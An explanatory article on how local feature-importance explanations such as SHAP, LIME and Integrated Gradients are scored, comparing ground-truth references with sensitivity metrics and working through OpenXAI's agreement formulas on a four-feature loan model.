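# Ground-truth and sensitivity metrics for evaluating local feature-importance explanations

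## Local feature-importance explanations and the two ways to score them

A local feature-importance explanation is a list of signed numbers, one for each input of a machine-learning model, that describes how much each input mattered for a single prediction. If a model predicts diabetes from eight measurements of a patient, the explanation has eight numbers. Roughly, a positive number means the measurement counted towards diabetes, a negative number means it counted against diabetes, and the size of the number shows how strong the effect was. The exact meaning depends on the method that produced the explanation. These explanations are called local because each covers one prediction, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all its inputs. A method that produces local explanations is called an explainer.

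People want such explanations because neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees involve too many operations for anyone to understand a prediction by reading the model's parameters. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives some typical uses. A clinician may want to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. A developer may want to find the irrelevant feature behind an error. In the United States, a lender that rejects a loan application must by law send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons, and researchers have proposed using explainers to write these notices.

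Two explainers often return contradictory feature importances for the same prediction, and there is no established correct answer to check them against. Researchers have therefore devised metrics to score explanations. Most of these metrics either compare an explanation with a reference or alter the features it ranks and measure how much the model's output changes.

### How five common explainers work

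The simplest explainer is the gradient, the partial derivative of the output with respect to each feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the output would change if only that feature moved slightly. Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's current value, so a feature whose value is zero gets zero importance even if its derivative is large.

Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline input, such as all zeros or the average case, to the actual input. For each feature, it averages the gradient along this path and multiplies the average by the feature's change from the baseline. The importances then add up to the difference between the outputs at the actual input and the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows why this is useful with a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises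 the output by about 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034. The gradient and Gradient × Input therefore both make the feature look nearly irrelevant, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 returns the full 0.993.

LIME and SHAP need to run the model but don't need its derivatives. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the importances. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the actual feature values one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each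 step, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. The importances sum to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. The computation needed for exact values doubles with every added feature, so people usually use approximations such as KernelSHAP, a weighted regression much like LIME's.

### Contradictory explanations of one prediction

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) used four explainers on one positive prediction from a neural network that predicts diabetes on the Pima Indians dataset. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both gave blood glucose a positive importance. But SHAP gave body-mass index a negative importance, as though this patient's value counted against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients gave it a positive one. A doctor who wanted to know whether the patient's weight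 contributed to the prediction would get a different answer depending on which of the two explainers they used.

This case does not seem unusual. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explainers on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Much of the disagreement between explainers arises because they approximate the model differently. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight popular explainers, including the gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a linear approximation to the model in some neighbourhood of the input. They differ in the neighbourhood and in how they measure the error. The gradient uses a vanishingly small region around the input, while KernelSHAP uses copies of the input with whole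 features switched off. No linear approximation fits a curved model everywhere. Han and colleagues formalise this in a "no free lunch" theorem: for any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear approximation could achieve over all inputs.

Even a single explainer can give different results when the user changes a setting. Sarpong and Commey take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where Integrated Gradients gives different results for two baselines, each correct for its baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), it splits the credit evenly, at ½ each. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second feature, because only that feature differs between the baseline and the input.

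So when two explanations contradict each other, the contradiction may be harmless, or one of them may misdescribe the model, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which. Han and colleagues report that practitioners fall back on rules of thumb such as personal preference. Researchers also rely on informal judgments. According to Rawal and colleagues, about a third of some 300 papers that proposed new explainers evaluated them by anecdote alone.

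### Faithfulness and plausibility

Scoring an explanation requires a standard for what makes it good. There are at least two, and people often confuse them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people.

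An explanation can have either quality without the other. Suppose a diabetes model has learned to rely on the patient's record number, because one clinic numbered its patients differently and happened to see sicker ones. An explanation that ranks the record number first would be faithful, though any doctor would find it absurd. If the explanation ranked glucose first instead, it would satisfy the doctor but hide the model's reliance on the record number.

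Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model made the prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. This seems right, since an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

They also warn against treating usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and so get better at telling the model's good answers from its bad ones, even though the highlights would have no connection to how the model reached its answers.

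Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness slightly differently, as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's *behaviour* for a particular input. This definition is easier to work with because anyone who can run a model can observe its behaviour by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs, whereas nobody can observe its reasoning that way. Inferring reasoning from behaviour requires a further assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg found underlying much of the literature. It holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Because that assumption is strong, conclusions drawn from a metric that uses only outputs are better supported when they are limited to the model's behaviour.

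Faithfulness cannot be measured directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. These proxies can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues showed that any two of three well-known tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

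Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. They argue that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful. Commonly used metrics at least have the right form for this, since they return a number.

### Ground-truth metrics and sensitivity metrics

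The usual division of these metrics comes from *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2022), an open-source benchmark package of datasets, trained models, explainers and 22 metrics. Eight of the metrics concern faithfulness, and *OpenXAI* divides them into two groups. The six "ground-truth faithfulness" metrics score how similar an explanation is to a reference, based on which features rank highest, in what order and with what sign. The two "predictive faithfulness" metrics, PGI and PGU (prediction gap on important and on unimportant features), are for cases where no ground truth is available. They measure how much the model's output changes after perturbing the features that the explanation ranks as important (PGI) or unimportant (PGU).

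Rawal and colleagues kept OpenXAI's eight scores and the division between them, but they call the two families "ground-truth based" and "sensitivity based" metrics. The newer names are better. OpenXAI uses "faithfulness" in both labels and so takes for granted what a sceptic would question, while "sensitivity" just describes the procedure. "Predictive" has also become ambiguous, because Rawal and colleagues propose a score of their own that measures how well the top-ranked features predict the model's output. That score uses no perturbation and no reference, so it belongs to neither family.

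A ground-truth metric measures how closely an explanation matches a reference explanation that the evaluator treats as correct. The reference may come from human annotators or from a stand-in such as the coefficients of a linear model. A sensitivity metric measures how much the model's output changes when someone alters the features that an explanation ranks. It usually involves the top-k features, which are the k features with the largest importances, ignoring sign. It differs from "max sensitivity", an established score that measures how much the explanation itself changes when the input changes slightly.

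The meaning of a ground-truth score depends on where the reference comes from. If people marked the features that ought to matter, a close match is evidence of plausibility, and Sarpong and Commey object that such comparisons conflate plausibility with faithfulness. If the reference comes from the model's own coefficients, the explanation is compared with the model itself, but most models that need explaining have no such coefficients. Sensitivity metrics avoid this problem because they require only the model and some inputs to run it on, but the evaluator has to choose how to alter the features, and the score depends on that choice.

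### A linear model with two correct explanations

A small example makes it possible to check all of this by hand. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a linear model on four features:

f(x) = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ + 0.3x₃ + 0.1x₄

The features are standardised, so each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an applicant who is average on every feature scores 0. One applicant has the values (0.1, −0.2, 2.0, −1.0). This person is close to average on the first two features, two standard deviations above average on the third, and one below on the fourth. Their score is 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.70.

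There are two natural ways to explain the model. The coefficient explanation is the set of weights, which is the same for every applicant. The contribution explanation multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average, so it differs from one applicant to the next.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's value | 0.1 | −0.2 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
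| Coefficient explanation | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rank by size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Contribution explanation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Rank by size | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Feature 1 falls from first place to last, and feature 3 moves to first. Two signs also flip. Feature 2 has a negative weight, but the applicant is below average on it, so it raised the score. Feature 4 has a positive weight, but the applicant's low value on it lowered the score.

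Both explanations are correct. The coefficients describe how fast the score would change with each feature. One more standard deviation of feature 1 adds 0.8, a larger change than the same step in any other feature would produce. The contributions describe what moved this applicant's score away from the average, and feature 3 accounts for 0.60 of the 0.70 difference. The coefficients are useful to an applicant who wants to improve the score, if the features are ones a person can change. An applicant who wants to know where the 0.70 came from needs the contributions.

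The standard explainers differ in which of these two explanations they return. Han and colleagues show that, for a linear model, the gradient returns the weights, while Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP return each weight times the feature's value. They confirmed this on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from World Health Organization data. A variant of LIME that adds random noise to the features, instead of switching them off, returns the weights. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula for SHAP is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the contribution explanation.

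Standardising the features makes zero and the average the same point, so it doesn't matter which of them is the baseline. When they differ, the choice can matter a lot. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a linear model that includes gender as a feature. With a baseline of zero, a man's gender gets an importance of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, although the model's predictions are identical. With the average as the baseline, the coding doesn't affect the importance.

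Specialists disagree about which of the two explanations an explainer should return. Han and colleagues treat recovering the weights as a basic check for explainers, and on continuous data they recommend the explainers that pass it. Chen and colleagues class the weight as a global explanation, one that describes the whole model, and offer the weight times the feature's value as a reasonable local explanation.

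## Choosing the reference explanation

A ground-truth score is only as reliable as the reference explanation behind it. Evaluators rarely have a correct explanation of a complicated model, so they have used substitutes: people's judgments of which features matter, the weights of simple models, the rules they wrote to generate synthetic data, and the output of another explainer.

### Human annotations

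*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019) collects seven text datasets in which annotators marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer. One task is to decide whether a film review is positive, and another is to decide from a clinical trial report whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. An evaluator treats the marked words as important and checks whether an explainer gives them the largest importances.

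Such annotations are incomplete even as a record of what people think. Words are only marked or unmarked, so the reference doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the answer, or which marked words matter most. Annotators often stop once they have marked enough evidence to justify the answer, and an explanation that picks out equally good evidence later in the text loses points. DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive annotations for some of their test sets for this reason. Annotators also disagree. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged across the datasets from 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 for fact-checking. The instructions can also restrict what annotators mark. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence when the two were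 unrelated, so a model that relied on the first sentence in those cases could never match them.

More careful annotation could fix these problems, but the annotators would still be looking at the text, not the model. DeYoung and colleagues accept this limit and describe agreement with the marked words as a measure of plausibility. Such agreement does not establish that the model relied on those words, and they score faithfulness separately.

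The same holds for images, where the reference is usually a region someone drew around the object. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) call it a crude assumption that the model uses the same features as people do.

Doctors would never mark the patient's record number as relevant, so a faithful explanation of the diabetes model that relies on it would score badly. An evaluator who chose an explainer by this score would end up with one that hides the kind of fault people use explainers to find.

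Jacovi and Goldberg argue on more general grounds that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful or supply the correct one in advance, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg add that explainers should work on wrong predictions as well as right ones, and that human-provided labels reflect ideas about what the model *should* do. For example, when a model classifies a hostile review as positive, the phrases that show the hostility are a poor guide to what went wrong.

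Accuracy alone does not show that a model uses roughly the evidence that people use, because the record number would also predict well on test data from the same clinics.

In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) ran seven explainers on an image classifier for 50 photographs that came with maps of where people had looked. They scored each explanation on two measures of similarity to the gaze map and six measures of correctness, which test whether the explanation predicts how the model's output changes when the image changes. Then they ranked the explainers on every measure. The rankings should correlate strongly if human agreement is a good stand-in for faithfulness, but the average rank correlation with the correctness measures was −0.48 for one gaze measure and −0.08 for the other.

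With only seven explainers to rank, most individual correlations were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that human agreement and correctness are negatively correlated. The results do count against using one as a substitute for the other. Xu-Darme and colleagues also included a fake explainer that ignores the model and always highlights the centre of the picture. It beat most real explainers on one of the gaze measures, presumably because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

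Human annotations are still the right reference for judging whether explanations will look sensible to users. The resulting score should be called plausibility.

### The weights of a linear model

A linear model's weights are part of the model, so comparing an explanation with them does not depend on anyone's opinion about which features should matter. Agarwal and colleagues use the coefficients of logistic-regression models (the coefficient explanation) as the reference for OpenXAI's ground-truth metrics. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) also uses linear models, but its reference is each coefficient times the feature's value, which is a contribution explanation with a baseline of zero.

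The choice of reference determines which explainer scores better. For the loan applicant in the earlier example, the gradient returns the coefficients, and SHAP returns the contributions, by Lundberg and Lee's formula. If the evaluator uses the coefficients as the reference, the gradient matches it exactly, while SHAP ranks the wrong feature first and gets two of the four signs wrong. If the evaluator uses the contributions, SHAP matches exactly and the gradient makes those errors.

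Logistic regression also passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability p. By the chain rule, the gradient of p with respect to feature i is p(1 − p)wᵢ. The factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every feature, so the gradient always has the same ranking and signs as the weights and cannot fail a test that uses only ranks and signs.

A method's settings also affect what it returns. Integrated Gradients normally returns contributions on a linear model, but Agarwal and colleagues turn off the final multiplication by the feature's change, which leaves an average gradient that is also proportional to the weights. They run LIME with small random noise around the input, which is the variant that recovers the weights. On logistic regression, OpenXAI reports perfect or near-perfect scores for the gradient and Integrated Gradients, and much lower ones for SHAP and Gradient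 × Input. Most of this difference follows from the definitions.

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) calls coefficients an "inappropriate" reference for LIME and SHAP. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) likewise describes gradients as unsuitable for judging any explainer that tries to split the output into parts. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) notes that a feature's gradient can be negative while its contribution is positive. Feature 2 of the loan applicant is an example.

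The objectors seem right about benchmarks that rank different kinds of explainer against each other. A low score for SHAP against the coefficients shows that SHAP does not return coefficients, which is already clear from its definition. But coefficients are a good reference for someone who wants to know how the output would respond to small changes in the input and is choosing among explainers that try to measure this.

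The alternative is to convert every explanation to the same form before comparing them. Carmichael and Scheirer convert them all to contributions. LIME fits its linear model to standardised data, so they divide each of its coefficients by the feature's standard deviation and multiply by the feature's value. SHAP measures contributions from the average, so they add the average contribution back.

An evaluator who chooses contributions still has to pick a baseline. Barr and colleagues use weight times value as the reference, which matches SHAP only when the features have a mean of zero.

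Correlated features cause a further problem for SHAP, whose formula for linear models assumes independence. For example, the model f(x) = x₁ ignores x₂. Suppose both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the input is (1, 1). If SHAP reveals x₁ first, the expected output rises from 0 to 1 and x₂ adds nothing. If it reveals x₂ first, the expected output rises to 0.8, because a high x₂ suggests a high x₁, and x₁ then adds only 0.2. Averaging the two orders gives x₁ an importance of 0.6 and x₂ an importance of 0.4. Whether 0.4 is a mistake depends on whether importance means "the model uses this feature" or "this feature's value is informative about the output". Many implementations avoid the issue by treating the features as independent, but an evaluator needs to know whether theirs does.

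Explainers mostly go wrong on curved models, as the gradient did on 1 − e^(−5x), and a linear reference cannot expose those errors. A good score on logistic regression therefore mainly shows that the software works.

### Synthetic data with known rules

To get a reference explanation for a neural network, evaluators can write a labelling rule, generate artificial data from it, train the network on that data, and treat the features in the rule as the important ones.

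Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer objected in 2021 that the rule describes the data, while the explanation is supposed to describe the model. Agarwal and colleagues restate the objection with four features. The labels depend only on A and B, but A is correlated with C and B with D. A model may learn to use C and D and still be very accurate. An explainer that correctly ranks C and D first will then look wrong. If C and D are exact copies of A and B, a model that uses C and D makes the same predictions on all the data as one that uses A and B, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Khakzar and colleagues similarly complain that CLEVR-XAI, a synthetic image dataset for testing explainers, does not guarantee that the model picks up the intended features.

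Agarwal and colleagues designed a generator called SynthGauss to remove this gap. It works as follows, with OpenXAI's default settings:

1. Place ten cluster centres in a space of 20 features, each at a distance of 6 from the origin along a different feature's axis.
2. Draw the points of each cluster from a normal distribution around its centre, with every feature varying independently and a standard deviation of 1.
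3. For each cluster, draw a mask of zeros and ones. Each feature has a 25% chance of a one, so about five of the 20 features matter in a typical cluster.
4. For each cluster, draw a weight between −1 and 1 for every feature, and set the weights of the masked-out features to zero.
5. Label each point by applying a function such as the sigmoid to the weighted sum of its features, with the weights of its own cluster.

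The mask then serves as the reference for every point in the cluster, and the weights rank the remaining features. Independent features are meant to rule out substituting A for C.

Agarwal and colleagues support the design with a theorem. If the features are independent, the clusters are well separated and each cluster has a single correct explanation, then the most accurate model trained on the data will follow that explanation in every cluster. They prove this by contradiction. If the most accurate model ranked the wrong features highest in some cluster, one could construct a more accurate model that ranks the right ones highest.

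Even if the theorem is correct, it applies only to the most accurate model possible. In the main text, Agarwal and colleagues extend it to "any accurate model", which the proof does not support. The logistic regression they trained on this data reached 81.76% accuracy, and the neural network reached 90.32%. The logistic regression has one set of weights for all inputs, so it cannot follow ten different rules. The network gets about one label in ten wrong, and the theorem does not establish which features it uses. For the published results, Agarwal and colleagues score the logistic regression against its own coefficients and give the network no ground-truth score, so the masks seem to play no part.

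The proof also relies on the claim that the model with the right ranking will be more accurate, which does not follow, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each output falls. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 wherever the true rule favours a positive label and 0.1 elsewhere, and a second model adds 0.05 × sin(x₃) to every output, where x₃ is a feature with no bearing on the labels. No output crosses 50%, so both models are equally accurate, and no model could do better. Yet at almost every input, x₃ is the only feature with a non-zero gradient in the second model. An explainer that ranked x₃ first would describe that model correctly but score badly against the mask.

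There is a less artificial problem too. Any model that has learned all ten rules must first work out which cluster an input belongs to, and the clearest sign is the feature along whose axis the cluster lies. Suppose the cluster at 6 on feature 3 has a mask that leaves feature 3 out. According to the reference, feature 3 is unimportant there. But if someone changed feature 3 from 6 to 0, the input would no longer look like a member of that cluster, and the model would have no reason to keep applying that cluster's rule. A gradient close to zero for feature 3 would be correct, since small changes do nothing. SHAP compares the input with the whole dataset, so it would be equally correct to give feature 3 some importance. The mask is a reference for local slopes only. (The features are also independent only within each cluster. Across the whole dataset, a value of 6 on one of the ten axis features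 makes a value of 6 on another very unlikely, so the data do not strictly meet the theorem's own condition.)

Synthetic data is still useful, but the evaluator has to check the trained model directly, for instance by slightly varying the features outside the rule and confirming that the output barely changes.

Khakzar and colleagues use the trained model to construct the test, without assuming what it learned from the data. They start from an image of random noise and adjust the pixels of a small patch until it strongly activates one of the model's outputs, such as "dog". They then create a second patch that activates a different output but leaves the "dog" output unchanged, whether or not the dog patch is present. A faithful explanation of the "dog" output should give this second patch no importance. The reference is reliable because they established it by running the model. However, it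 covers only two patches, and a noise image with two synthetic patches is unlike anything the model was trained on, so an explainer that passes may still fail on photographs.

### References derived from additive models

Additive models give a richer reference than linear ones, and the evaluator still knows exactly what the model learned. Their output is a sum of functions that each take one feature or a small group of features: F(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … These functions can have any shape. For any input, the value of each function is the contribution of its feature or group. Carmichael and Scheirer computed these contributions for 2,000 randomly generated formulas, for models that add up smooth curves fitted to data, and for neural networks assembled from separate subnetworks.

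The reference explanation still needs a fixed baseline, because adding 5 to f₁ and subtracting 5 from f₂ changes both contributions without changing the model. Interactions are harder to attribute. In F(x) = x₁ + x₂x₃ at the input (1, 2, 3), the first feature contributes 1 and the product contributes 6. The model doesn't determine how to divide the 6 between x₂ and x₃, but most explainers return a separate number for each.

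Carmichael and Scheirer solve this with an algorithm called MatchEffects. It links each part of the model to every part of the explanation that shares a feature with it, then puts all connected parts in the same group. The evaluator compares the model's total with the explanation's total for each group. If an explainer returns (1, 2, 4) for this input, the groups are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, the totals are 1 and 6 for both the model and the explanation, and the explanation gets a perfect score. So would (1, 10, −4), because the comparison ignores how a group's total is divided among its features.

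The test can detect less when the groups are coarser. If a model has one interaction that involves every feature, there is only one group, and any explanation whose importances add up to the output gets a perfect score. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge in the 2021 paper that this would make the evaluation pointless for most deep neural networks. They propose reporting the average overlap between the linked parts, from 0 to 1, alongside the score. For the formula above it is 0.75, because x₁ matches exactly while x₂ and x₃ each cover only half of the product.

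SHAP did far better than LIME on this test. Carmichael and Scheirer measured error as cosine distance, which is 0 when two explanations point in the same direction. On three tabular datasets, SHAP's average error never exceeded 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949.

Much of this result again follows from the choice of reference. For an additive model without interactions, SHAP's importance for a feature is by definition the value of that feature's function minus its average, and the evaluators add the average back. LIME estimates a slope, and multiplying the slope by the feature's value does not give the contribution of a curved function. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the slope is 6, so the product is 18, but the contribution is 9. LIME's linear model makes up the difference with an intercept, which is not assigned to any feature.

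Carmichael and Scheirer's results on interactions are more informative. On the synthetic formulas, all the explainers they tested disagreed more with the reference as they added features and as the interactions became more numerous and involved more features. Exact Shapley values would still match the reference after the grouping, because all the credit for a product goes to the features in it. SHAP's growing error therefore presumably comes from the approximations needed to compute it, a real fault that users of SHAP on large models would want to know about.

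### Another explainer as the reference

Evaluators who have no other reference may be tempted to trust a reputable explainer and score the others by how closely they match it, or to score each explainer by how closely it matches the rest. Koenen and Wright mention a benchmark that uses Shapley values as the ground truth. Barr and colleagues tried the second approach, rating each explainer by its average distance from the others, with a distance that compares the overall shape of two sets of explanations.

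They acknowledge the distance's limits. It measures only how similar explanations are, not how good they are. With only two candidates, each is equally far from the other, so the result is always a tie. If most candidates are poor, the winner will probably be poor too.

The lending model shows that consensus can mislead even when every candidate is correct. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP all return the contributions, so the gradient, which returns the weights, would be outvoted four to one. If an evaluator added the noisy variant of LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, three explainers would return the weights and the vote would be four to three. The result depends on which candidates the evaluator includes, and agreement between explainers that share a baseline or a formula is not independent evidence.

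One explanation method can legitimately serve as the reference for another only when the second approximates the first. KernelSHAP, for example, approximates Shapley values, which can be computed exactly for a model with few features. Comparing the two measures the approximation error, and if it is large, KernelSHAP needs more samples. A small error shows that KernelSHAP has computed Shapley values accurately, but not that those values describe the model faithfully.

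## Computing agreement with a reference

OpenXAI uses six agreement metrics to measure how closely an explanation matches a reference explanation. The metrics come from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which introduced them to measure how much two explainers disagree about the same prediction, without assuming that either one was right.

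### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues began by interviewing 25 data scientists, for half an hour each, at three American companies in technology and financial services. All of them used explainers such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work, and 88% almost always ran more than one on the same prediction. When asked what makes two explanations disagree, 84% cited different top features, 76% different signs, 72% a different order among the top features, and 64% a different relative order among particular features they cared about. One participant often checks whether salary matters more than credit score in loan approvals. Another had seen two explanations of the same loan denial disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

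Hardly anyone compared the importances themselves. 24 of the 25 (96%) thought that values from different explainers are not directly comparable, since LIME and SHAP, for example, measure different quantities. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two explainers is informative only if both use the same baseline, the same path from it, the same way of perturbing inputs and the same rule for what the model outputs when some features are missing. By that standard, keeping only the ranks and signs removes differences in units but not differences in what the values mean, which is why the two correct explanations of the loan applicant still rank the features differently.

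Krishna and colleagues turned the data scientists' answers into six formulas. Agarwal and colleagues then used the same formulas in OpenXAI, with a reference in place of the second explanation. A low score there counts as a mistake by the explainer, rather than just a difference between two explainers. The formulas give the same result if the two explanations swap places, so the reference is the standard only because the evaluator treats it as one.

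### The six formulas

Let n be the number of features, and let C be the set of features that are among the top-k features of both the explanation and the reference. A feature's rank is its position when the features are in order of absolute importance, with the largest first. Four of the metrics use only the top-k features:

- Feature agreement = (number of features in C) / k
- Rank agreement = (number of features in C with the same rank in both) / k
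- Sign agreement = (number of features in C with the same sign in both) / k
- Signed rank agreement = (number of features in C with the same rank and the same sign in both) / k

The other two apply to any set of features the user selects. OpenXAI uses all n of them.

- Rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. This is Spearman's coefficient for rankings without ties.
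- Pairwise rank agreement = (number of pairs of features in the same order in both) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Rank correlation ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, and the other five metrics range from 0 to 1. Signed rank agreement never exceeds rank agreement or sign agreement, and neither of those exceeds feature agreement.

For the loan applicant, we use the coefficient explanation (0.8, −0.6, 0.3, 0.1) as the reference and score the contribution explanation (0.08, 0.12, 0.60, −0.10) against it. With k = 2, the top features are 1 and 2 in the reference, and 3 and 2 in the contribution explanation. They share only feature 2, so feature agreement is 1/2. Feature 2 ranks second in both, so rank agreement is also 1/2. It has opposite signs in the two explanations, so sign agreement and signed rank agreement are both 0.

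Over all four features, the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 in the reference and 4, 2, 1, 3 in the explanation. The differences are −3, 0, 2 and 1, and their squares sum to 14. Rank correlation is therefore 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. Of the six pairs of features, only two are in the same order in both rankings (2 above 4, and 3 above 4), so pairwise rank agreement is 2/6.

Feature 4 raises both of these modest scores, though it hardly matters in either explanation. Krishna and colleagues also tried versions of the last two metrics that use only features in the top k of at least one explanation. For k = 2, that leaves features 1, 2 and 3, which the two explanations rank in reverse order, so rank correlation drops to −1 and pairwise rank agreement to 0.

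The ranks must ignore sign. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) state this rule in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, where they train neural networks so that explainers will agree about them. They give tied features the average of the ranks those features span. Passing the signed importances to a standard Spearman function would give 0 for the loan applicant instead of −0.4, because feature 2's large negative weight would put it last.

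Ties are common in some references. In most human annotations, all the marked words tie for first place. Feature agreement still works if k is set to the number of marked words, but rank agreement doesn't, because the marked words have no order to compare.

### Choosing k or averaging over it

The four top-k metrics depend heavily on k, and changing k affects them differently. The bottom row of this table gives the expected score of an explanation that ranks the features at random and picks each sign by a coin flip.

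| k | Shared features | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Signed rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | all | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Random average | | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Feature agreement is always 1 when k equals the number of features, n, because both top-k sets then contain every feature. Smaller values of k can also inflate the score. For example, two sets of three features chosen from four must share at least two, so the score at k = 3 is at least 2/3. In general, when k is more than half of n, the score is at least (2k − n)/k. Choosing k features at random scores k/n on average.

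With rank agreement, by contrast, random guessing scores 1/n for every k, and the contribution explanation's score in this example peaks at k = 2 and then declines. Someone could therefore make the contribution explanation look good by reporting feature agreement at k = 3 or rank agreement at k = 2, or make it look bad by reporting either metric at k = 1.

To avoid picking a k, Agarwal and colleagues compute each top-k metric for a range of values, plot the scores against k and report the area under the curve, which is effectively an average over k. This uses more of the ranking and gives extra weight to the top features, since a feature that both explanations rank first counts towards feature agreement at every k. But the average also includes large values of k, where feature agreement is almost always high. Random guessing would average 0.63, so an average of 0.54 is worse than chance.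 The contribution explanation also does worse than chance on sign agreement, signed rank agreement, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, although it contains no errors.

The score also depends on which values of k are averaged. The appendix to *OpenXAI* describes averaging over every possible k, but the published scores seem to average only over k up to about a quarter of the number of features. On a home-equity loan dataset with 23 features, random explanations should average 0.52 over all k, but *OpenXAI* lists 0.149, close to the 0.152 expected from k = 1 to 6. On an income dataset with 13 features, it lists 0.188, close to the 0.192 expected from k = 1 to 4. Anyone who averaged over all k and compared the result with these tables would think their explainer was much better than it is.

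Another option is to give small values of k more weight. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with rank-biased overlap, a weighted average of feature agreement over all k. With the paper's settings and only four features, 42% of the weight still falls on k = 4, where the score is always 1. The contribution explanation gets 0.61, and even a completely reversed ranking would get 0.52. To interpret any of these averages, an evaluator needs the score of a random explanation on the same data.

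### How much explainers disagree

Krishna and colleagues applied the six metrics to six explainers: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. One of their models was a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. It used seven features to predict whether a commercial risk tool had rated a defendant high-risk. For most of the 15 pairs of explainers, rank correlation was negative on several defendants.

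With k = 5, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be slightly higher than the other metrics. Much of this difference comes from how the metrics are defined. Any two sets of five features chosen from seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Random guessing would average 0.71 on feature agreement, compared with only 0.14 on rank agreement.

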